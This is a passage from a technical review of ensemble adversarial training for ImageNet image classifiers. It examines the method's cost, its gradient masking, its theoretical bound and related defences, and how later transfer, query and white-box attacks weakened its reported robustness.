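Tramèr and colleagues tested all three trained networks with attacks computed on the same three holdout models, which they had not used as sources: Inception v4, ResNet v1 with 50 layers and ResNet v2 with 101 layers. The holdouts resemble the networks used in training, since Inception v4 is a successor of Inception v3 and the 101-layer ResNet v2 is a deeper version of one of the sources. Good results on them are therefore stronger evidence of robustness to attackers who use similar architectures than to attackers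 in general.

The paper also mentions similar results when the attacker used Inception ResNet v2 to attack both Inception v3 models. This is a fair extra test only for the three-source model, because Inception ResNet v2 was one of the four-source model's training sources.

The Inception ResNet v2 weights are still easy to obtain. Hugging Face's *Ensemble Adversarial Inception ResNet v2* explains how to load a copy ported from TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's *inception_resnet_v2.tf_ens_adv_in1k* hosts the 224 MB file under the Apache 2.0 licence. Retraining takes more work because the code that Tramèr and colleagues published trains only the small MNIST networks, and they tested it with Python 2.7 and TensorFlow 1.0.

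### How much the network still trains on its own examples

With three sources, each supplies a third of the adversarial examples. Half of the inputs are unaltered, so examples computed on the network itself make up a sixth of everything it sees:

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{6}$$

With four sources the share is an eighth. In the single-step training of Kurakin and colleagues it was a half.

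The absolute numbers differ less, because ensemble training ran longer. The three-source Inception v3 processed about 360 million images, counting repeats. About 60 million of these were adversarial examples computed on the network itself, compared with nearly 120 million for Kurakin and colleagues' network. The four-source version had about 45 million. These networks therefore still had many chances to learn to weaken attacks computed on themselves, but at least two thirds of their adversarial examples came from sources they couldn't influence.

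### What it costs

Fixed networks have fixed gradients, so it is possible to compute their attacks once for the whole training set and store them. Step-LL needs only the sign of the gradient, which takes one bit per pixel value and serves for every budget. For 1.2 million images with 268,000 values each, that comes to about 40 gigabytes per fixed network. (It works neatly only if the images themselves don't change. Random cropping, which is common in ImageNet training, would complicate it.)

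With stored gradients, ensemble adversarial training needs an extra forward and backward pass for only one batch in $n$ to compute the attack, where $n$ is the number of sources. If an ordinary training update takes 1 unit of computation, single-step adversarial training on half the batch takes about 1.5. Ensemble training would take about 1.17 with three sources and 1.13 with four. On this basis, Tramèr and colleagues describe their method as requiring less computation per batch than standard adversarial training.

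Instead of storing the gradients, they kept all the networks in memory and computed the attacks during training. This forced them to halve the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16. The two Inception v3 networks then needed 280 epochs, or 450,000 updates, to converge, compared with 187 epochs, or 150,000 updates, for Kurakin and colleagues' network.

Multiplying the compute per epoch by the number of epochs gives a rough comparison for Inception v3, assuming the fixed networks take about as much compute to run as the trained one.

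| Training method | Cost per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 1.5 | 187 | 280 |
| Ensemble, three sources, as run | 1.5 | 280 | 420 |
| Ensemble, three sources, with stored gradients | 1.17 | 280 | 327 |

As run, ensemble training took about 1.5 times as much computation as single-step training. Even with stored gradients, the extra epochs would have cancelled the saving. But the last row may overstate the computation needed with stored gradients. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the slow convergence partly to the harder examples and partly to the smaller batches, which stored gradients would have made unnecessary.

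Training slowed much less for Inception ResNet v2, which took 175 epochs compared with about 160 for a baseline network. The extra computation is modest compared with that of multi-step training.

Ensemble adversarial training also slightly reduced accuracy on clean images compared with standard single-step adversarial training. For Inception v3, top-1 error rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with three sources of adversarial examples and to 24.2% with four. For Inception ResNet v2, it rose from 19.8% to 20.2%.

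### Less gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues again measured how much of the achievable loss a Step-LL attack reaches, to check whether the outside examples had reduced gradient masking. A low share means the gradient misleads the attacker.

| Training | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 17% |
| Single-step adversarial | 7% | 8% |
| Ensemble, three sources | 13% | 14% |
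| Ensemble, four sources | 18% | not trained |

With four sources of adversarial examples, ensemble adversarial training left Inception v3 with a gradient almost as informative as that of the undefended network. When Inception v3 was trained on single-step adversarial examples, a random step followed by a gradient step was a stronger attack than two gradient steps. After ensemble training, two gradient steps were again the stronger attack, as expected if the gradient is informative.

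These figures measure only gradient masking. The standard Inception v3 has the best ratio in the table but hardly any robustness, so the four-source network's 18% shows that attacks can use its gradient, but not how often those attacks fail.

Tramèr and colleagues also repeated their search for mutually perpendicular adversarial changes on the three-source Inception v3, and found large sets around only a small fraction of images. The search follows the gradient, so this result is more trustworthy than the similar one for the single-step network. But an iterated attack with access to the weights still defeats the ensemble-trained networks about as often as it defeats the single-step one, so adversarial examples remain near most images even if this search misses them.

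### Decoupling or diversity?

Ensemble training decouples most of the attacks from the network being trained and makes the examples more varied. Tramèr and colleagues think the decoupling matters more, because adding a fourth source increased variety but barely changed the worst error under transferred attacks, which fell from 34.0% to 33.4%. The error under the network's own Step-LL attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%.

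They attribute the rise to training on a smaller share of adversarial examples generated from the network itself. Reduced gradient masking could also contribute, since Step-LL is a stronger attack when the gradient is more accurate. If so, some of the apparent loss reflects a more accurate measurement of robustness.

The comparison is inconclusive because adding the fourth source also reduced the network's own share from a third to a quarter. A clean test would hold that share constant and vary only the number of fixed networks, but none was run.

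The MNIST results are mixed. For two of the four architectures, a single fixed network gave most of the improvement against transferred attacks, which supports decoupling. For a third, which has only fully connected layers, one fixed network raised the worst-case error from 32.5% to 38.6%, and it took three to lower it to 29.8%.

The fourth architecture provides the best evidence for diversity. It uses input dropout, which randomly deletes part of each image during training. When this network trained only on its own FGSM examples, the attack still reached 8% of the achievable loss, compared with 1% without the dropout layer. Tramèr and colleagues believe that dropout varied the attacks much as ensemble training does. Variety can therefore reduce masking even without an outside network, at least on MNIST. They did not use input dropout in their ImageNet networks because earlier work had found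 that it significantly reduces accuracy there.

On balance, decoupling is probably the larger effect on ImageNet, but the evidence for this is one comparison between two networks.

### What the generalization bound promises

Training on attacks from a few networks is useful only if the resulting robustness extends to attacks from others. Tramèr and colleagues support the idea that it does with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of training a model on one kind of data and applying it to another. Here the training data are images altered by $k$ known attacks, and the new data are images altered by a future attack.

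Let $\hat R$ be a network's average loss on $N$ training examples drawn equally from the known attacks $\mathcal{A}_1,\dots,\mathcal{A}_k$, and let $R^*$ be its expected loss under the future attack $\mathcal{A}^*$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every network in the family $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat R-R^*\big|\;\le\;\operatorname{disc}+2\mathfrak{R}_N+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

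The last two terms account for the limited amount of training data. $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family could fit random labels, and it shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The discrepancy term doesn't shrink with more data:

$$\operatorname{disc}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}\big[h_1(x')=h_2(x')\big]-\Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}\big[h_1(x')=h_2(x')\big]\Big|$$

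The term compares how often two networks from the family give the same answer on images from a known attack with how often they do so on images from the future attack. It uses the pair with the largest difference between these two rates, and averages that difference over the known attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the discrepancy is small if the networks that resist the known attacks best also resist the future attack best.

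If a network misclassifies 25% of the images produced by the training attacks, and there is enough data to ignore the last two terms, then its error under the future attack is at most 30% when the discrepancy is 0.05. A discrepancy of 0.5 raises that limit to 75%, which is a weak guarantee.

The discrepancy is likely to be large in practice. Label leaking showed that networks can learn to recognize the pattern an attack leaves in an image, so a flexible enough family of networks will contain two that agree on images with one attack's pattern and disagree on images with another's. For such a pair the difference approaches 1, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%.

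The theorem gives a useful guarantee only against attackers who are "not much stronger" than the known attacks. If the family includes a network that labels every image correctly, choosing it as $h_2$ makes the agreement rate equal to the accuracy of $h_1$. The discrepancy must then be at least as large as the gap between a network's error under the known attacks and its error under the new one. A much stronger attack therefore makes the discrepancy large, and the inequality still holds but is too loose to rule out a high error rate under that attack.

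For the same reason, the theorem offers no protection against an attacker who has the weights. That attacker can tailor the changes to the trained network and fool it on almost every image, even if examples from the fixed networks rarely do. The discrepancy is at least as large as the difference between these two error rates. Strong transfer attacks cause the same problem, and in a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that later transfer attacks substantially reduced their networks' accuracy.

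The proof also leaves out the clean images and the adversarial examples computed on the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues say that it extends easily to both. That is plausible for the clean images, but less obvious for the network's own examples, whose distribution changes with every update. They thought stronger guarantees were out of reach for ImageNet, so they relied mostly on experiments rather than the theorem.

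### The three kinds of adversarial training compared

Ensemble adversarial training is meant to defend against transfer attackers. Tramèr and colleagues define such an attacker as one who knows the training procedure and the architectures of all the networks, including the fixed ones, but not the random choices made during training. In their experiments, the attacker also had the same training images, which made the test slightly harder than the definition requires.

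| | Single-step | Ensemble | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of adversarial examples | The network in training | That network and two or three fixed ones | The network in training |
| Gradient steps per example | 1 | 1 | Several, often 10 |
| Cost per update (ordinary training = 1) | About 1.5 | About 1.5, or 1.1 to 1.2 with stored gradients | About 11 with ten steps |
| Attacker addressed | One who takes a single step along the network's own gradient | One who transfers examples from another network | One who has the weights |

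The compute figures for single-step and ensemble training are for batches that are half adversarial, as in the early ImageNet networks. The PGD figure is for fully adversarial batches, as in the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

PGD training also computes its examples on the network being trained, so in principle that network could learn to weaken the attack. This is much harder than with a single-step attack, because PGD recomputes its direction at every step. PGD training also covers transfer attackers, since a white-box attacker can do anything they can.

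The single-step column describes the method as it stood in 2017, before Wong and colleagues improved it.

The main reason for accepting the narrower aim of ensemble training was the compute PGD required on ImageNet, and that reason has weakened. In their 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues write that other researchers have since scaled multi-step training to ImageNet, with results that supersede their own. They call multi-step training the state of the art for a fixed type of perturbation "whether in a white-box or black-box setting". A new defence that beats only an ensemble-trained network has therefore beaten a method that its inventors consider outdated.

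### One network, and nothing votes

Ensemble adversarial training produces one network. The "ensemble" is the group of networks that supply training examples, although in machine learning the word usually means several networks that classify each image together, by voting or by averaging their outputs. The fixed networks in the group are not used after training, so the trained network takes no more computation to classify an image than any other network of the same architecture.

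Some other defences do use several networks together, and it is easy to confuse them with this one. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train all the members at the same time and average their predictions. Their method, ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), adds a reward to the training objective:

$$\alpha\cdot\text{entropy of the averaged prediction}+\beta\cdot\log(\text{diversity})$$

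The diversity of an ensemble is the squared volume spanned by its members' vectors, where each vector holds the probabilities that a member assigns to the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. For two members it equals $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. The aim is that a change to the input that pushes one member towards "cat" should push another towards "truck", so that the average still favours the correct class.

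Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the optimum: the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the correct class, as in ordinary training. The entropy term makes the members leave some probability on the wrong classes, which the diversity term can then spread out.

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that disagreement about wrong classes doesn't stop attacks from transferring between ensemble members. In ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, 60 to 70% of the adversarial examples that fooled one ADP member also fooled another, compared with 3 to 6% for DVERGE.

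DVERGE directly targets the weaknesses that ensemble members share. It takes two images, say a cat and a ship, and alters the ship within a perturbation budget until one member's internal features resemble those it computes for the cat. The image still looks like a ship to a person, and the other members train to label it "ship". Each member is used in turn to generate these images and trains on the ones generated from the others, so the members' weaknesses keep diverging.

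DVERGE is similar to ensemble adversarial training, but Yang and colleagues distinguish the two. Tramèr and colleagues' method trains a single network using examples computed on other networks, which stay fixed. In DVERGE, all the networks train, and none uses examples computed on itself.

They also point out that a DVERGE member can succeed without becoming robust. Image datasets contain many patterns that help predict the label, but people can't see them and a small change can destroy them. A member can resist the others' adversarial examples by relying on different fragile patterns. The same reasoning should apply to the fixed sources in ensemble adversarial training. A network can resist their examples by avoiding the patterns the sources rely on, and still have other weaknesses that an attacker with its weights will find. This would explain why the method helps against transfer attacks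 but does little against white-box ones.

DVERGE has the limits that this argument predicts. Yang and colleagues concede that its accuracy is still "quite low" under white-box attacks and under transfer attacks with large budgets, and they suggest combining it with PGD training. The combination is more accurate than PGD training alone on clean images and under transfer attacks, but less accurate under white-box attacks with larger budgets. Yang and colleagues worked only on CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so neither method provides a ready baseline for ImageNet.

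### A later defence against transfer attacks

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) returned to the narrower aim of stopping transfer attacks. They call the white-box attacker unrealistic and instead assume an attacker who computes adversarial examples on publicly available networks. Their defence uses a game-theoretic analysis of the interaction between attacker and defender, and they tested it with 24 public networks and 11 attack algorithms.

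On ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these transfer attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was 78%, only two points below an undefended network's. If the assumption about the attacker holds, PubDef offers a much better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than PGD training does.

However, the comparison favours PubDef, because the other model was trained for a harder task. The 62% doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who has PubDef's own weights, so it shouldn't be compared with a white-box figure. The assumption that attackers lack the weights also fails as soon as someone publishes or steals them. For example, Tramèr and colleagues released the weights of their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 in 2017, after which anyone could attack it with full access.

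## Transfer tests: attacks made without access to the network

Tramèr and colleagues judged ensemble adversarial training mainly by transfer attacks computed on three holdout models. They took 10,000 random test images, limited the perturbation to 16/256 and used five attacks: Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD. They ran each attack on each holdout model separately and on all three together, producing 20 sets of altered images. For each network, they reported the highest top-1 error on any of the 20 sets.

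| Network | Training | Clean error | Worst transfer error | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 51.2% | 29.2 |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 40.8% | 18.8 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three sources | 23.6% | 34.0% | 10.4 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, four sources | 24.2% | 33.4% | 9.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 44.4% | 24.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
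| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, three sources | 20.2% | 27.0% | 6.8 |

The last column is approximate because the clean errors come from the full test set. For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training removed nearly three quarters of the error that the best attack added to the undefended network, and clean error rose by only 0.6 points. For Inception v3, the benefit was slightly smaller and clean error rose slightly more. The difference between its three-source and four-source versions is within sampling error, since each figure has a margin of about 0.9 points.

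Later papers mostly test only images that the target classifies correctly, and report the attack's success rate, the share of these images that the target then gets wrong. The 33.4% error of the four-source Inception v3, by contrast, includes the 24.2% of images that it misclassifies without any attack. If attacks rarely correct a mistake, the success rate was about 12% (9.2 points out of 75.8). The same calculation gives 14% for the three-source Inception v3 and 9% for the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. Comparing the raw 33.4% with a later success rate of 40% would therefore badly understate how much attacks have improved.

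The attacks were the weak part of this test. FGSM was the strongest of the five because the iterated and randomized attacks transferred poorly, and combining the holdout models didn't help. The "worst case" was therefore a single-step attack closely related to the one used in training. The networks clearly resisted the transfer attacks that existed when Tramèr and colleagues trained them, but better ones appeared within months.

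### The NIPS 2017 competition

Some of the better attacks came from a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe its rules and results in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted programs to one of three tracks: defences, attacks that only had to cause an error, and attacks that had to produce a chosen label. The organizers then ran every attack against every defence.

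An attack program received the images and a budget but could not query the defences. The organizers drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixel levels for each batch of 100 images, and gave each program 500 seconds per batch. For the final round, they collected 5,000 new images that fitted ImageNet's classes and kept them secret so that nobody could tune a program to them.

A defence $d$ scored its average accuracy over the set of attacks $A$ and the $N$ images:

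$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the defence gives the altered image $a(I_k)$ its correct label $y_k$ and 0 otherwise. After the contest, the organizers also computed a worst-case score, the defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack.

Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 took part as a baseline and won the first development round with a score of 95.3%. The next best of the 70 entries scored 89.9%. But the organizers had chosen easy images, and the network classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly, compared with 79.8% on the ordinary test set. The first-round attacks therefore lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.6 points.

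Tramèr and colleagues then released the weights, and most of the leading teams built their final entries on them. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks.

| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoiser in front of four networks | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding in front of the released network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
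| 24 | Random perturbation in front of the released network | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | The released network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

(That 95.3% won both the first round and the final is a coincidence. Different defences achieved it, against different attacks.)

The average score is a poor guide to security because it includes many weak attacks. Of the 156 attacks, 65 were designed to produce a chosen label, which hardly ever works on an unknown network. A real attacker would use the best attack available, and by that standard the winner was a bad choice and the best defence finished 24th. Even the worst-case scores somewhat overstate security, because three quarters of the images had perturbation budgets below 16 levels.

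Attackers had the released network's weights by then, so its 1.9% is not really a transfer result. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. The winning entry in the any-error track computed its images on eight networks at once, including the released one and three other adversarially trained networks.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case than the winner. But two of the winner's four networks were also ensemble-trained, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The released network did worst of all when used alone, so ensemble training can't explain the 53.6% by itself.

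More likely, the attackers knew the network but not how images were processed before reaching it. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose median filter took fourth place, illustrated this with an experiment. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, here two by two pixels. He attacked the released network with and without the filter, at a budget of 16 levels, and measured its error.

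| Networks on which he computed the attack | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven undefended networks | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| Four adversarially trained networks, including the target | 94.4% | 30.6% |

The filter made the defence slightly worse against attacks from other networks, but removed two thirds of the errors caused by attacks computed on the target itself. The sample was probably only 160 images, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/160. The filter seems to have worked by disrupting a precise match between the attack and the network, and it gave no protection against attacks that lacked this match. The attacker in this experiment ignored the filter when computing gradients. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences of this kind had already failed against attackers who knew about them.

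### Why the source network matters

In a transfer attack, the attacker chooses an algorithm and a network to run it on. Tramèr and colleagues varied the algorithm a good deal, but all their holdout models were undefended.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow computed attacks on a different source network, an Inception v3 they had trained on multi-step adversarial examples with a logit-pairing penalty. The most effective attack, an ordinary iterated one that steps towards a randomly chosen class, cut the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

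The 66.6% is Tramèr and colleagues' own worst result for the four-source network, restated as accuracy. The two figures therefore come from different sets of attacks, and the drop shows the effect of adding a stronger attack. The attack success rate rose from about 12% to about 38%.

Most of that gain must come from the source network. Dong and colleagues ran a plain iterated attack on each of four undefended networks, and it fooled the same four-source Inception v3 on only 6 to 9% of images. They used the same perturbation budget as Kannan and colleagues and a very similar algorithm. The two studies used different images, and Kannan and colleagues targeted a random class, which if anything should have made their attack cause fewer errors.

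Kannan and colleagues suggest that the attack was so strong because its source had trained on multi-step examples. They did not test this effect separately from that of logit pairing, which their source also used. They also describe the earlier attacks as coming from networks trained on one-step or two-step examples, although the holdout models had no adversarial training. Later evidence supports their suggestion, however. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that attacks computed on the adversarially trained ones transferred better than attacks computed on standard ones. They conclude that publishing a robust network carries a risk for other networks, and that evaluations should measure both how well a network resists attacks and how well attacks computed on it transfer.

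This seems to contradict an earlier result from Tramèr and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made a network a worse source of transfer attacks. Step-LL examples from a standard Inception v3 fooled an undefended Inception v4 on 39.2% of images, but examples from the version trained on single-step examples fooled it on 31.1%. Inception ResNet v2 showed the same pattern, with 36.6% and 30.9%.

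Gradient masking probably reconciles the two findings. It weakened attacks computed on a single-step-trained network against every target, while multi-step training leaves an informative gradient. To fool a multi-step-trained network, an attacker has to change features that survive small perturbations, and other networks are likely to use those features too. Describing a source network only as "adversarially trained" is therefore too broad, because the kind of adversarial training can make transferred attacks stronger or weaker.

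Attackers can also mix undefended and adversarially trained networks as sources. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the competition, computed an attack on seven networks: five undefended ones, the single-step-trained Inception v3 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. He held out the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks for testing, and the attack fooled them on 62.8% and 58.1% of images at 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues had reported that their three-source Inception v3 was not vulnerable to examples from the four-source version. That was true for their attacks, but an attacker may still gain from having one of these networks as a source.

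At first, the ensemble-trained network still did best under the stronger test, with a worst transfer accuracy of 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues report 46.7% for their own Inception v3 with logit pairing and 36.5% with plain multi-step training. Their multi-step training was a first attempt at this scale, though, so its low score is weak evidence of what the method can do. They recommended that tests of transfer robustness on ImageNet include attacks from a network trained on multi-step examples. A defence paper that uses only attacks from undefended networks has probably reported too high an accuracy.

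### Better algorithms: momentum, input diversity and translation

Dong and colleagues compare the poor transfer of iterated attacks to overfitting. The attack fits the details of one network's loss so closely that it produces an image only that network misclassifies. Three methods reduce this problem, and all three papers tested them on the ensemble-trained networks.

The first adds momentum. Instead of following the current gradient, the attack follows a running total of all the gradients so far:

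$$g^{t+1}=\mu\, g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The division puts every gradient on the same scale. With $\mu=1$, the value that worked best, old gradients count as much as new ones. The direction then changes less from step to step, which helps the attack pass over local peaks that other networks don't share.

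Momentum attacks computed on a single undefended network fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on at most 15.7% of images. Dong and colleagues then attacked several networks together by averaging their logits, or raw class scores. They took four undefended and three ensemble-trained networks, attacked six of them at 16/255 and tested on the seventh. With momentum, the attack fooled the three-source Inception v3 on 37.6% of images, the four-source version on 40.3% and Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3%. Without momentum, the rates were 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%.

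The second method, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), computes each gradient, with a probability of one half, on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. A change that still works after random resizing is less likely to depend on the details of one network. Several of the same researchers had used random resizing and padding as their defence in the competition, where it came second. Combined with momentum, the attack reached 44.6%, 44.5% and 39.4% on the same three networks in a similar six-to-one experiment.

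In the same experiment, Xie and colleagues also ran the momentum attack without input diversity and got success rates of 22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8%, far below those that Dong and colleagues had reported. The attack and target networks were the same, but Xie and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget (15 levels), a different step size and different images. The two papers' results for momentum differ by as much as 15 points, which is more than the gains that some papers present as progress. Success rates can therefore be compared within one paper but hardly ever between papers.

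The third method came from asking why attacks on undefended networks transfer so poorly to defended ones. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, mapped which parts of a picture each network relies on. Undefended networks relied on similar regions, but defended networks relied on different ones. An attack concentrated on the undefended networks' regions can therefore miss those a defended network relies on.

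Their remedy is to find one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction there are $15\times15=225$ copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But a convolutional network gives nearly the same gradient for a slightly shifted image, apart from the shift itself. It is therefore enough to compute one gradient and average its shifted versions, which amounts to blurring it:

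$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$$

Here $W$ is a 15-by-15 grid of weights, largest in the middle, and $*$ is convolution. The method adds almost no computation and combines easily with the other two.

The 2019 tests also give the best comparison of the methods, because they all use the same 1,000 competition images, the same budget of 16 levels and the same four undefended source networks.

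| Attack | Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, four sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Input diversity | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity and translation | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The last row matters most for the original claim because its attacker is the kind Tramèr and colleagues had in mind, with four ordinary public networks and no adversarially trained ones. The attack still fooled Inception ResNet v2 on 78.0% of images, while the strongest attack in their own tests fooled it on about 9%. The two tests used different images, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The same attack also fooled the top three competition defences on about four in five images.

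The original test mostly measured robustness to weak transfer attacks. Ensemble training did make attacks harder, and Inception ResNet v2 is more robust than Inception v3 in every row. But a defence paper that still quotes 27% error as this network's transfer result is using a figure that was out of date by 2019.

Trained networks, as well as gradient steps, can produce transferable changes. The competition team iwiwi trained a network to turn clean images into adversarial ones, using eight public classifiers as training targets, and came fourth in the any-error track. Its attack took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner's. The altered images contained shapes like jigsaw pieces, and classifiers labelled many of them "jigsaw puzzle". Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Xiao and others on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where ensemble-trained networks withstood a network-generated attack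 and often did better than networks trained on iterated examples. The two results don't conflict, because iwiwi trained directly against the released ImageNet networks.

### Do these networks still tell attacks apart?

By 2019 the three ensemble-trained networks had become standard targets for papers about transfer attacks, because they were free to download, they ran on the usual image size, and earlier papers had used them. Undefended networks had also become too easy to fool. In the six-to-one experiment of Xie and colleagues, the strongest attack fooled undefended networks on 71 to 81% of images but ensemble-trained ones on only 39 to 45%, so attacks on the ensemble-trained networks had more room to show an improvement.

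Papers on transfer attacks were still using these networks as targets in 2023. *The Ultimate Combo*, which combines several image transformations into one attack, uses all three ensemble-trained networks and the single-step-trained Inception v3 as its adversarially trained ImageNet targets. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* uses two of the three and the single-step-trained Inception v3. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* uses both ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks and an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, along with six other defences.

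These networks can still be used to rank attacks that rely on a single undefended source. In the 2019 tests of Dong and colleagues, the best such attack had a success rate between 37% and 61%, depending on the source and the target. With four undefended sources, success had already reached 78 to 85% in 2019, so a new attack has little room to improve. The usual test set has only 1,000 images, which gives a success rate of 50% a margin of error of about three points either way, so a new method that leads by one or two points may not be better.

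Results on the three targets are also closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because an attack that beats one of these networks will nearly always beat the others. Tramèr and colleagues trained all three by the same method, on overlapping sets of source networks, and two share an architecture. In the table above, the three columns rise together from row to row.

Network labels can also be ambiguous. The path-augmented paper calls its third target "IncRes-v2" with the suffix "adv". In Tramèr and colleagues' naming, "adv" without "ens" means the single-step-trained network, whose worst transfer error was 34.5%, compared with 27.0% for the ensemble-trained version. Other papers write "ens" for the ensemble-trained version. Most recent work also uses PyTorch copies of weights that came from TensorFlow. The patch-mask paper warns that success rates may therefore differ slightly from those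 in the original papers, and it rightly reruns all the attacks it compares on the same copies.

The newest benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), computes attacks on a ResNet-50 by default and tests them on other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The defences include adversarial training, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, and DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model before classification. This is a better way to rank attacks than testing on the three old networks, because the targets differ in both architecture and type of defence. A high success rate on the old networks mainly shows that an attack can beat single-step training from 2017, and is not evidence about current robust networks.

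### Query attacks

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target doesn't need a source network. Tramèr and colleagues sketched such an attack but did not test it. If the target returns its confidence scores, the attacker can slightly change one pixel value at a time and estimate the target's gradient from how the scores change. The attacker can then use this estimate in a randomized single-step attack.

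Estimating the gradient for Inception v3 takes about 268,000 queries per picture, one for each pixel value. Tramèr and colleagues report that, with exact gradients, the randomized attack fools the ensemble-trained networks nearly two thirds of the time, about as often as it fools the single-step-trained Inception v3. An attacker willing to make that many queries could therefore expect to cause roughly twice the error that the original transfer attacks did, without seeing the weights. Ensemble training does nothing to prevent this and may even help the attacker by making the gradient more informative.

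Nudging single pixels also uses queries inefficiently. Square Attack, the query attack in AutoAttack, needs only a small fraction of that number, and it still lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested by about a quarter of its clean value. The network was different and the budget smaller, so the result can't be compared with those for the ensemble-trained networks, but it shows that an attacker can do considerable damage without the weights or a source network.

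How much this matters depends on the system under attack. Dong and colleagues dismiss query attacks as impractical because they need too many queries, and a service that limits or monitors requests may well notice thousands of near-identical pictures. The gradient estimate also fails if the service returns only the winning label, but other query attacks need only that label to search for the boundary between two labels. A claim of security against "black-box" attacks that rests only on transfer tests leaves out all of these query attacks.

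## White-box tests: attacks made with full access to the network

An attacker who has the weights needs neither a source network nor queries, and ensemble adversarial training gives almost no protection against such an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues report that their networks do not resist iterated Step-LL, or Step-LL with a random first step, when the attacker computes these on the network under attack. They left out the figures because the error rates were similar to those of the single-step-trained Inception v3, which kept only 1.5% accuracy under the iterated attack at 16 levels.

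Even Step-LL, the attack used in training, causes slightly more errors after ensemble training than after single-step training (26.0% compared with 21.4% on Inception ResNet v2). Tramèr and colleagues argued that when a network's weights are secret, iterated attacks matter only if they transfer from another network, which in 2017 they rarely did.

### Five kinds of training under ten-step attacks

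Kannan and colleagues published the missing figures in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran eight attacks, four with a single gradient step and four with up to ten, and reported each network's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Every attack targeted either a random class or the least likely one, with a perturbation budget of up to 16/255. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

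| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 1.5% | 5.5% |
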